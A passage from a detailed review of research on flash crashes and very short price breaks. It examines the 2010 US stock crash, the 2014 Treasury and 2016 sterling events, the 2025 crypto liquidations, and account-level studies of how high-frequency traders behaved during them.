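With the same two-second limit, the rate in 2014 was almost the same as during the financial crisis. By 2021 it was more than twice as high. However, 492 of that year's events took place on 28 January, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. Henrichs and colleagues link them to a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces traders who have bet against a share to buy it back, pushing the price up further. Without that day, the 2021 rate is still more than 80% above the 2014 rate.

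The events were also unevenly spread in the earlier period. Financial companies made up 16% of the 2007–2008 sample but had 46% of the events, including 717 for Morgan Stanley alone. Without financial companies, the rate for those years drops from 5.8 to 3.7 events per share per year. The banking crisis therefore raised the earlier average considerably, and 2014 was not obviously quieter for a typical company.

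The samples also differ in ways that simple adjustments can't fix. The 2007–2008 study took every S&P 500 share that traded continuously through both years, while the later study selected 100 liquid shares for each year. Only 81 shares appear in both the 2014 and the 2021 lists. Coarse timestamps could add or remove events in the earlier data. Many of the later events occurred outside official trading hours, so those rates are not comparable with any count limited to the official session. Shares that trade more often also have more chances to produce a run of ten trades in one direction. The safest reading is that sub-second events were still common in 2021 and may have become more common, but one unusual year is not enough to establish a trend.

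*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that about a dozen sub-second events a day were still occurring across the American stock market, close to the average of 14 a day between 2006 and 2011. The paper took this estimate from another source and did not make a new count, so the figure shows only that the events had not disappeared.

Slower price breaks seem to have become rarer. Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, studied extreme falls in the best quotes that reversed during the same trading day. The average daily frequency was 1.03% between 1993 and 2013, and 0.34% between 2010 and 2013. If these figures are the share of stocks affected on a given day, the average stock had about 2.6 such days a year over the full period and fewer than one a year from 2010. Extreme rises were as frequent as extreme falls.

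The size of this decline is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on the method. Gao and Mizrach's 2013 working paper gave an average of 0.64% for 1993 to 2011. Adding two quiet years could not have raised the average to the later version's 1.03%, so they must have changed how they measured or selected the breakdowns. In both versions, they found fewer breakdowns after the introduction of Regulation NMS, which includes Rule 611.

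This could be reconciled with the findings of Golub and colleagues, who blame the same regulation for sub-second events. A breakdown can last for minutes or hours, and closer links between exchanges could make these long disruptions rarer while sweep orders cause very short ones. Trading also changed in many other ways over those two decades, so the timing alone does not show that the regulation caused the decline.

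Gao and Mizrach also found that breakdowns were more likely when shares moved together. Past levels of high-frequency trading helped to predict this common movement, as did past trading in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade as a single share. This doesn't prove that either kind of trading caused the common movement, because something else, such as worrying news, could have caused both the trading and the movement. Still, the finding fits other data on large one-minute moves from 2001 to 2013, which Braun and colleagues discuss. The monthly number of those moves fell only slightly, but it became more common for many shares to move at once, a change that counts for individual shares would not show.

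### Jumps that finer data turn into bursts

The precision of the data also affects how researchers classify an event. Economists distinguish a jump, in which a price goes from one level to another with no trades in between, from a burst of volatility, in which it makes many smaller moves in quick succession. A feedback loop needs a succession of moves, because each reaction follows an earlier one.

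Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014), in *Fact or friction*, measured how much of the total variation in prices came from jumps. They used more than four billion observations from January 2007 to March 2011, covering the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index, two index funds and three exchange rates. The usual test compares two sums. Realised variance adds up the square of each return, where a return is the percentage change from one price to the next. Bipower variation instead multiplies the size of each return by the size of the one before it and adds up the products, with a scaling factor. The share due to jumps is

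jump share = 1 − (bipower variation / realised variance).

A true jump is one large return between two small ones. Its square is large, but its products with its neighbours are small, so the jump share rises. In a burst of volatility, large returns sit next to one another, so the sum of squares and the sum of products grow together and the jump share stays near zero.

When the researchers sampled prices every 15 minutes, jumps seemed to account for 11.9% of the variation in Dow shares. The figure fell to 7.3% with five-minute samples, and to 1.3% when they used every trade and averaged neighbouring prices to remove noise. A simulation showed that infrequent sampling can inflate the figure because the test registers a burst of volatility as a jump. The simulated prices had no jumps, but their volatility tripled for 15 minutes.

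The main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In five-minute data, the crash appears to contain several very large price jumps, but the record of individual trades shows a fast, continuous fall, with trades at prices all the way down. Programs could therefore have reacted to one another's trades during the fall, although the trade record does not show that they did.

These findings are compatible with the big single steps in the quotes during sub-second events, because the amounts involved are small. A typical Dow share in the sample had a yearly volatility of about 32%, or a variance of about 0.10. Six events a year, each a move of 1.4%, would add 6 × 0.014² ≈ 0.0012, or about 1.2% of that variance. Even if every sub-second event were a genuine jump, the total would fit within the 1.3% that Christensen and colleagues found. Their method could also miss some events, because it is designed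 to ignore isolated, short-lived prices far from the rest of the market. Averaging neighbouring prices may also smooth away a fall that lasts 20 trades and reverses at once.

### How both explanations can hold

A large order and cancellations can both contribute to the same event, though they are often presented as rival explanations. In the earlier worked example, the sale of 900 shares started the price fall, and the cancellations that had thinned the order book made it five times as deep.

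All three research teams would count such a fall as support for their preferred explanation, if the seller used a sweep order and the fall came with enough trades to qualify as an event. Golub and colleagues would see a sweep order, Braun and colleagues a large step in the quote, and Henrichs and colleagues a big move on low volume. The percentages in these studies are therefore not shares of a single total, and a high figure for sweep orders does not imply a low figure for cancellations.

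Golub and colleagues' data contain direct evidence of this overlap. They classified 3,488 of their 5,140 events as sweep-initiated. In 1,953 events, or 38%, they found that no trade hit the best quotes on display, which they take to mean that traders had already cancelled them. These two figures add up to 301 more than the total, so at least 301 events must have involved both a sweep and vanished quotes. The real number is probably much higher, because a regression found no significant link between the type of event and the disappearance of quotes. If the two were unrelated, about 1,300 events would have involved both. The regression is crude, because it treats the three types of event as points on a numerical scale. Delays in the public data feed could also make some quotes seem to have vanished when they were only out of date.

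Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser, said in 2011 that a sudden withdrawal by market makers, the firms that quote prices continuously, was generally not the cause. The 38% figure does not contradict him, because quotes can disappear in response to a fall that something else began. The evidence for a feedback loop depends on whether the traders cancelled before or after the first sale. Timestamps in the 2008 and 2010 data were accurate to 25 milliseconds, while the fastest traders of the period could respond to a change in the quotes in two or three milliseconds, so about ten rounds of reaction could fit within a single timestamp. The nanosecond data from 2021 show the order of trades and quote changes much more precisely, but they still do not identify the firms that sent them.

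## Official inquiries into crashes that lasted minutes

Regulators can demand records that show who sent each order, information that public trade data leave out. They have used this power mainly after flash crashes, which are large enough to alarm investors and governments. The best-known inquiry concerns the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered.

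### The official account of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, the staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash. They traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling for much of the day when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor, which the press named as the fund company Waddell & Reed, owned shares and wanted protection against further losses.

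The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Investors use volume targets to avoid swamping a market, because the program sells more slowly when trading is light. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. According to the official account, high-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume". The resales raised the volume, and the program then sold faster.

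Simple arithmetic shows when this feedback loop becomes dangerous. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute for reasons of their own. Each contract that the program sells leads to k contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and every resale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

S_next = 0.09 × (B + kS).

If k is below 1/0.09, or about 11, the selling rate settles at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k). The table uses an invented value of 20,000 for B.

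| Contracts traded for each one sold (k) | Program's eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 |
| 3 | 2,466 |
| 6 | 3,913 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing |

In this loop, the price falls because sales speed up while the number of buyers willing to keep the contracts stays the same. This can happen even if no program monitors the price.

By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book. At its average pace over the roughly 20 minutes it took to complete its whole sale, the program could have used up those orders in 17 seconds. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before trading paused automatically for five seconds. The price then rose back to its pre-crash level by 2:55.

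The fall spread to shares through arbitrage. Traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Many firms' automated systems then stopped trading because prices had moved so far. With ordinary buy orders gone, some sales were made at stub quotes, absurd prices that firms posted only to meet a duty to quote at all times. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Some Apple shares traded at almost $100,000 each.

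The Accenture trades came after the futures had begun to recover, so the worst share prices did not simply follow the index down. In *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*, Flood describes one reason for firms to stop trading. Exchanges cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. A firm that bought Accenture for a penny and resold it at $20 could have its purchase cancelled but remain bound by the sale. It would then have to buy the share back at about $40, losing about $20 a share. The withdrawal of firms that feared such cancellations made extreme prices more likely.

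### Doubts about the large sale

CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, objected to the emphasis on one seller. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes CME's statement that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. These figures are a weak defence because the program targeted 9% of volume and would have had a share close to that whether or not it was driving the market down. The total volume also includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth.

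The timing of the sales is a better objection. By the official figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 while prices were rising. Selling on this scale was therefore not enough by itself to make prices collapse, and its effect must have depended on how many buyers were present.

The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's trading records. An early version of their paper, quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, concluded that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause. However, other traders sold heavily about 300 milliseconds after the seller's trades, and the price dropped sharply as they did. People cannot react that quickly, so programs probably did most of this selling. The programs may have been reacting to the large seller, or to market news that had also raised the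 volume and so prompted the seller's program.

Nanex, the data company that defined sub-second events, blamed a different trader. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, told Euromoney that someone had bought 3,000 of the seller's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, which used up the buy orders at ten price levels. He thought the sudden repricing of funds and shares then overwhelmed the systems that distribute market data. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the official findings. The official account also describes fast traders quickly reselling the large seller's contracts, but the two versions differ over whether one resale mattered more than all the others.

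### Delayed prices and broken links between markets

Nanex also found that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reached the public data feed up to 24 seconds late. The exchange's computers timestamped each quote only after it had waited in a queue, so old prices looked new. Brokers had to send orders to the exchange displaying the best price, but some of those prices no longer existed. Jeff Donovan of Nanex told Flood that the delays began at the same time as the steepest part of the fall and might have been its primary cause.

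The NYSE confirmed the delays but said that heavy trading caused them and that they did not contribute to the crash. The match in timing is consistent with both views. Nanex itself found that short delays were common and could appear when the rate of quotes merely doubled. Crashes like this one were uncommon, so short delays alone cannot be enough to cause one, though delays of 24 seconds may have done more harm.

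Aldrich and colleagues found a similar problem in the reports of SPY trades, which became later and later from about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the trades as late, as the rules required, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause in futures, so it is hard to tell which helped prices to recover. Traders may have returned because the pause gave them time, because they could again see which prices were current, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence on this point preliminary.

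Menkveld and Yueshen focus on the links between exchanges. When a large seller lowers the price in one market, arbitrageurs normally buy there and resell in other markets, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers everywhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only local buyers. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices for the same security on different exchanges moved unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed, both in the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares that crashed most. 3M's price on the BATS exchange, for example, diverged from its price elsewhere just before the plunge.

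In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale. At the worst moment, he writes, the lowest selling price for the E-mini was more than 1% below the highest buying price for SPY. He also suggests that a measure of price gaps could warn investors three to ten minutes ahead, much longer than the seconds that Menkveld describes.

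In the official account, arbitrage spread the crash, while in this account a lack of arbitrage deepened it. Both can be true if arbitrageurs first carried the selling from futures to shares and then withdrew. However, the price gaps measure arbitrage only indirectly, because an exchange whose quotes arrive late will also seem out of line with the others when prices are falling quickly. Menkveld and Yueshen's published paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence as "suggestive".

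### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them. Large false sell orders can make other traders expect prices to fall. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted using an automated program between January 2009 and April 2014.

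The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme order book imbalance on several days, including 6 May 2010. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in other cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his orders "may have contributed" to the 2010 crash.

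Sarao's admission establishes that he broke the law and distorted the order book, but the crash might still have happened without him. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with order-book records accurate to the millisecond. The imbalance was real, but it lay at prices far from the current one, and on the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had almost no relationship with later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs watched these distant orders and withdrew because of them.

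Navinder Sarao spoofed for more than five years, and the crash of May 2010 was the only one of its kind in American shares during that time. His orders could have made the market more fragile that day, but something else must explain why that day was different.

### US Treasuries on 15 October 2014

The next major inquiry covered a sudden rise in the price of US government bonds, or Treasuries. A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, falls when its price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell by 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and then rebounded. The price moved only about 1.4% in each direction, but this was the deepest government bond market in the world and no news explained the move.

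*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff from the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other public bodies, states that the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points over the whole day. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and important policy announcements explained all three. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly weak report on retail sales, which came out more than an hour before the sharpest move.

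The staff had records of individual participants' trades and still found no single cause. Several large trades took place before 9:33, but they were not unusually large compared with other days. Investors' overall positions changed little during the 12 minutes. Buyers started more of the trades while prices rose, and sellers started more while prices fell, which is common when a market moves strongly in one direction.

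Depth had already dropped sharply in the hour before. Banks and fast trading firms then withdrew in different ways. Banks quoted wider spreads, and for a time they offered few or no Treasuries for sale. The fast firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities, so spreads alone would have shown only the banks' withdrawal. The fast firms accounted for most of the lost depth and also started most of the trades that used up waiting orders.

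The event differed from the 2010 crash in two ways. Prices of Treasuries and Treasury futures stayed closely linked, so a breakdown in arbitrage cannot explain the move. Trading also continued throughout at record volume, and prices reversed without a halt. One similarity was that the futures exchange's computers slowed just before 9:33, under a surge in order cancellations. The staff could not say whether the slowdown helped cause the price move.

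### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and quickly regained most of the loss. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, the first phase lasted only about eight seconds, and the lowest price was either $1.06 or $1.12, depending on the data provider. Currencies trade on many separate platforms and directly between banks, so even an inquiry lacks the complete record that a futures exchange would have.

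Three months later, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published an investigation by central bank staff, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). It attributes the fall to several factors and gives particular weight to the time of day. Dealers in London had gone home and few sterling specialists were working in Asia, so a moderate amount of selling could move the price much further than it would have at noon.

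Two kinds of automatic selling made the pound's fall worse, according to the BIS press release *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). The first came from stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level. The second came from dealers who had sold options that pay out when the pound falls. These dealers protect themselves by selling pounds, and have to sell more as the price drops. Neither feedback loop requires speed or similar trading strategies, because the selling follows from contracts and instructions already in place.

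Chris Salmon of the Bank of England said in a speech, *Market Functioning* (2017), that both people and programs withdrew when the price of sterling began to swing. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, attributes part of the fall to investment banks and other dealers "deserting the market". Trading in sterling futures also paused during the crash. More than a year later, the regulator wrote that nobody could yet say precisely what had started the fall. The BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reports that traders suffered no significant losses.

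### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Automatic selling played a larger part in the crash of cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025. Most of the evidence comes from research papers that use public trading records. The selling took place in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders often hold them with high leverage, so a trader might put up $10 to hold a position worth $100. A 10% fall then wipes out the deposit. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange's software liquidates the position, or closes it by force, usually shortly before the deposit is gone.

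Suppose traders used leverage to buy a coin at $100. They hold 500 coins in positions worth 20 times their deposits, 1,000 at 10 times and 400 at 5 times. If we ignore the safety margin, the exchange liquidates these positions when the price falls to $95, $90 and $80 respectively. Bad news then pushes the price down to $95. Every 100 coins sold lower the price by $1 in a thin market and by 50 cents in a deeper one.

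| Forced sale | Price afterwards, thin market | Price afterwards, deeper market |
|---|---|---|
| 500 coins at $95 | $90.00 | $92.50 |
| 1,000 coins at $90 | $80.00 | not triggered |
| 400 coins at $80 | $76.00 | not triggered |

The same news causes a fall of 24% in the thin market and 7.5% in the one twice as deep. The fall is smaller in the deeper market because the first sale no longer sets off the second.

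If the price drops too quickly, the exchange cannot close a position before the loss exceeds the deposit. For example, if a trader put up $10 to hold one coin at $100 and the exchange can find a buyer only at $85, the trader has lost $15, which is $5 more than the deposit. As a last resort, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging. It picks a trader who has profited from the fall and closes that trader's position at $90 instead of $85, which takes $5 of profit to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) stresses that a published rule determines which profitable traders pay, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the exchange applies the rule in real time.

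Auto-deleveraging can stop a cascade because the exchange closes a losing position against a winning one instead of sending another sale to the order book. It can also cause new selling. Some of the winning traders bet on a fall only as a hedge for coins they owned. Once the exchange closes that bet, they are exposed to any further drop and may sell their coins.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines the public transaction records of the exchange Hyperliquid. The exchange forcibly closed about $2.05 billion of positions on 10 October, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. One wave of $177 million consisted mainly of smaller coins, and a later wave of $387 million consisted mainly of large coins such as bitcoin and ether. Bitcoin, ether and solana fell by roughly 10% to 20% that day, while several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value. Thinly traded coins would be expected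 to fall further if market depth determines how far forced selling moves a price, but smaller coins also tend to fall further on bad news.

The papers differ about what set off the cascade. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) treats it as a shock from tariff news and dates its onset to 20:50 UTC, 26 minutes before the burst of auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls it a "collateral-depeg" cascade, meaning that tokens traders had pledged as security lost their expected value. The news could have come first, with the fall in collateral value later amplifying the cascade.

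This is hard to test on Binance, another large exchange, because it no longer provides records of individual liquidations. Researchers have to infer forced sales from changes in the number of open contracts and in the flow of orders. Hyperliquid's records are much better, but a cascade that spread across exchanges may have looked different on each.

### Comparing the four events

| Event | Trigger | Amplifier | End |
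|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | Large automated sale in a falling market, disputed | Selling tied to volume, resales by fast traders, withdrawal of buyers | Recovery after a five-second futures pause and the labelling of late data |
| Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None found | Thin order books and fewer offers from banks and fast firms | Prices reversed while trading continued |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | None clearly found | Stop-loss orders, options hedging, withdrawal of dealers | Quick rebound, with no agreed single cause |
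| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | Tariff news | Forced sales, possibly failing collateral | Not established, though auto-deleveraging closed many positions |

The factors that amplified these events were more alike than the factors that triggered them. Traders withdrew orders in the first three events, and in all but the Treasury event investigators also identified rules that made programs sell more as trading sped up or prices fell. Such rules are easier to establish than a reaction programmed into a firm's private software, because investigators can read them in a contract or an exchange's manual. The fact that investigators identified no such rule in the Treasury event is therefore weak evidence that there was no feedback loop.

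A more basic limitation of the inquiries is that regulators investigate markets that have failed. Suppose market depth dropped sharply before all four crashes. If it dropped just as sharply on 400 other days without a crash, such a drop would precede a crash only about 1% of the time. Inquiries into crashes alone cannot establish how many such days there were, so they cannot show how dangerous any of these conditions is or how often a market absorbs a similar shock.

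Comparisons with ordinary days help only a little. The Treasury staff found that firms traded with themselves more often than usual during the 12 minutes, but such trades also occurred on other days, and the staff could not say whether they had any causal connection with the price move. Ordinary days also do not show what happens when a similar shock hits a market and prices hold. The research on crypto has the same gap. *Where does the criticality live?* and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* both compare seven episodes between 2022 and 2025, all of them cascades.

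Aldrich and colleagues found a closer comparison to the 2010 crash in 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any earlier day. The E-mini's price followed a similar path that afternoon and message traffic reached a higher peak, but there was no crash. Heavy traffic in a nervous market is therefore not enough to cause a crash. The comparison doesn't establish what role the large sale played in 2010, because they identify no similar sale that afternoon and exchanges had changed some of their safeguards since then.

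The SEC and CFTC staff found one earlier sale of similar size by the same investor in the year before the crash. The investor took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that time, and the market absorbed them. The investor traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The market was also calmer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the selling rule from that of market conditions.

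## Account-level records: what fast traders did when prices broke

Account identifiers, which public price data lack, link each trade to its buyer and seller. Researchers can use them to add up an account's trades and find what it held at any moment, and to compare its behaviour in a crash with that on an ordinary day.

The most complete study of this kind is another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017). It covers every account that traded the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May 2010, about 12,000 on a normal day and 15,422 on the day of the crash. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the records include all of each account's trading in it. No firm was required to keep quoting prices.

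For each trade, the records list both accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and which side's order had been waiting in the book. They leave out orders that never traded, so they would not show a firm cancelling its buy orders.

### Sorting the accounts

The exchange does not label its traders, so the researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, which they call intermediaries. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its position at the end of the day could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from that final position by no more than 0.5% of daily volume. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day with a position of up to 500 contracts, and during the day would normally stay within 50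 contracts of its final position.

The 16 most active intermediaries were classified as high-frequency traders, and they accounted for 34% of volume on the three ordinary days. The other intermediaries, nearly 200 slower accounts with 10% of volume, were classified as market makers. Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their volume were classified as fundamental buyers or sellers, and were probably large investors. Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that probably includes many arbitrageurs.

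The researchers chose the intermediaries by their trading on 3 to 5 May, before the crash on 6 May. The intermediaries' small positions on those three days therefore follow from the definition. Their small positions on 6 May are a finding, because a fast trader who built up a huge position that day would still have counted as a fast trader.

### Small positions against a large sale

Over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups' combined net position stayed below 6,000 contracts, while the large investor was selling 75,000.

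This comparison exaggerates the gap, because other investors were also buying. A better measure is the shortfall in long-term buying. While prices fell, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, nearly six times the most the intermediaries ever held. Figures in the paper's 2014 version show that opportunistic traders took on about 31,000 contracts, or more than nine-tenths of the shortfall. Kirilenko and colleagues think these traders could hold so many because they were selling shares at the same time, which would fit the official account of how the crash spread.

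The high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes of the fall. Shortly before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price dropped further. Although 2,000 contracts is far fewer than 75,000, it was a lot for an order book that was nearly empty by then. The market makers held the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

The fast traders' high volume was a misleading measure of how much they could absorb. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined position changed by only about 200. Much of this was what the official report describes as "hot potato" trading.

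### Whether the traders changed their behaviour

Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with a regression that relates each group's trading in a given second to recent price changes:

Δy_t = α + φΔy_(t−1) + δy_(t−1) + β₀Δp_t + β₁Δp_(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp_(t−20) + ε_t

Here y is the group's position in contracts, Δy is the change in that position over one second, and Δp is the price change in ticks, each a quarter of an index point. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group returns to a small position. On ordinary days it was −0.005 for high-frequency traders, so they shed about 0.5% of their position each second and would halve it in about 140 seconds, compared with about 175 seconds for market makers.

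The β coefficients measure the response to prices. The researchers estimated them for normal trading, then measured how much they changed during the crash and the recovery. Adding these changes to the normal values gives the following responses to a one-tick fall, where plus means buying and minus means selling.

| Group and timing | Normal trading | Price crash | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders, same second | −31 | −33 | +9 |
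| High-frequency traders, next second | −15 | −12 | −5 |
| Market makers, same second | +15 | +1 | +1 |
| Market makers, next second | +1 | −11 | −5 |

Market makers normally bought as the price fell, which slows the decline. During the crash they almost stopped buying, and sold about 11 contracts in the following second. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this as a delay in the usual pattern, because the changes across all the seconds roughly cancel out. But in a market that falls for 13 minutes, even a short delay removes buyers when sellers need them. The 2011 version of the paper adds that about half the market makers closed their positions and left after the pause.

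High-frequency traders sold as prices fell on ordinary days, and they continued to do so in the crash. Only one of their 21 price coefficients changed significantly while prices fell. In the recovery, they sold about nine contracts for each tick that the price rose, whereas on ordinary days they bought 31. A joint test of the crash coefficients showed no significant change for this group, but the reversal in the recovery is too large to dismiss.

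The finding of no change during the fall is also imprecise. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the margin of error for the same-second response runs from about 19 to 47 contracts. The fast traders could have become 40% more or less responsive without the test detecting it. The ordinary-day regressions explain only 2% to 3% of the second-to-second variation in the groups' trading. They also cannot separate cause from effect, since selling lowers prices and lower prices prompt selling.

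### Trading just ahead of a price change

The records also contain evidence of the sniping described earlier. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34% of all aggressive sales (sales to buyers whose orders were already waiting). They made 55% of the last 100 such sales before the highest price offered by buyers dropped, but only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. Market makers' share barely changed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude in their summary for LSE Business Review that fast traders "are not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers".

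The 2014 version explains why this is profitable. Suppose the remaining buy orders at 1,000.00 index points are for only 100 contracts. Fast programs sell to those buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back one tick lower and make $1,250, while slower market makers who bought at 1,000.00 take the loss. If the selling stops, the fast programs can often buy the contracts back at about the price they sold for.

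On a calm day, this makes each price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. In a crash there are many more price changes to exploit. The best buying price dropped in this way 4,377 times on 6 May, compared with an average of 1,354 times on the previous three days. The fast traders' share of the last 100 sales fell from 55% to 39%, but with so many more drops, they still made about 2.3 times as many of these sales as on an ordinary day. A program can therefore do more to push prices down even if its rules stay the same.

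### Three versions of one paper

The paper's conclusions about fast traders softened between 2011 and 2017. According to the 2011 version, they did not trigger the crash, but their responses "exacerbated market volatility". The 2014 version states that they contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The 2017 abstract reports only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

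The evidence changed much less. The 2011 version had already found that fast traders did not alter their behaviour, and the regression results for the crash are the same in the 2014 and 2017 versions. The two claims are compatible, because a trader who always sells as prices fall can worsen a crash without changing his behaviour.

The data are good evidence that fast traders did not start the crash, since their positions were small and they were buying in its first minutes. The 2011 version also argues that they could not have prevented it without dramatically altering their strategies, which is convincing given a shortfall of 34,000 contracts. They plausibly made the crash deeper, because they sold when the order book was nearly empty. Working out how much deeper would require an estimate of how far prices would have fallen if they had kept their contracts or stayed out of the market, and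 none of the three versions provides one.

Confidentiality also limits the evidence, because the researchers could publish results only for groups of accounts. A combined position of zero could mean that eight firms held 1,000 contracts each and eight others had sold the same amount. The 2014 version says that other researchers will probably never be able to check the results, and that the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first findings came out.

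### One share or several at once

A single crash cannot show what fast traders usually do when prices move sharply. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) covers tens of thousands of smaller moves in shares on NASDAQ in 2008 and 2009. Sokolov, one of the researchers, included the accepted version of the study in a thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

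NASDAQ identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders and marked their side of each trade, but did not name the individual firm. The researchers divided trading in 40 large companies into ten-second intervals, removed the part of each price change that the overall market explained, and selected the largest 0.1% of the remaining changes. This gave 45,200 events with an average price change of 0.48%. Most would be too small or too slow to meet Nanex's definition of a sub-second event.

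In the average event, the fast traders' waiting orders absorbed 2,539 shares of trading in the direction of the move, and their own aggressive orders added 2,296 shares in that direction. They therefore traded a net 243 shares against the move, but this average combines two opposite patterns.

| Type of event | Proportion of events | Fast traders' net trading in each company |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 43% | 1,296 shares against the move |
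| Two or more companies at once | 57% | 549 shares with the move |

Fast traders dampened the move when one company's shares jumped or fell alone. When two companies' shares moved together, their net effect was about zero, and with three or more they added to the move. They provided more net liquidity when price changes were larger, with 116 shares in the quarter of events with the smallest changes and 546 in the quarter with the largest. When several events occurred on the same day, they traded against the first four but generally stopped after that.

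There was little sign that fast traders caused the events. They did not favour either direction between 20 and 10 seconds beforehand, and in the last 10 seconds they traded slightly against the coming move.

Sokolov and his co-authors think risk limits explain the difference between single and joint events. They estimated what the fast traders stood to lose in the next ten seconds if prices turned sharply against them. The figure was $287 in intervals without an event, $936 when one company was affected and more than $5,000 when over ten were. The increase is more informative than the amounts, which are tiny for 26 trading firms but include only shares acquired in the previous ten seconds.

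News is another possible explanation. About two-thirds of the events occurred between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, when one announcement could change the value of many companies. Fast traders would then have a reason to trade with the move even if they were far from their limits. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need each firm's positions and its trades on other exchanges. NASDAQ handled only 30% to 40% of trading in these shares, so a firm that bought there could have been selling elsewhere.

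### Shorter events and paid market makers

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about fast traders on the same exchange, after studying 74 NASDAQ companies of all sizes from 2008 to 2010. They found the behaviour of fast traders ambiguous in events that met Nanex's definition. When they selected extreme price changes over 1.5 seconds, they found that fast traders significantly worsened the moves, while slower traders helped prices to hold.

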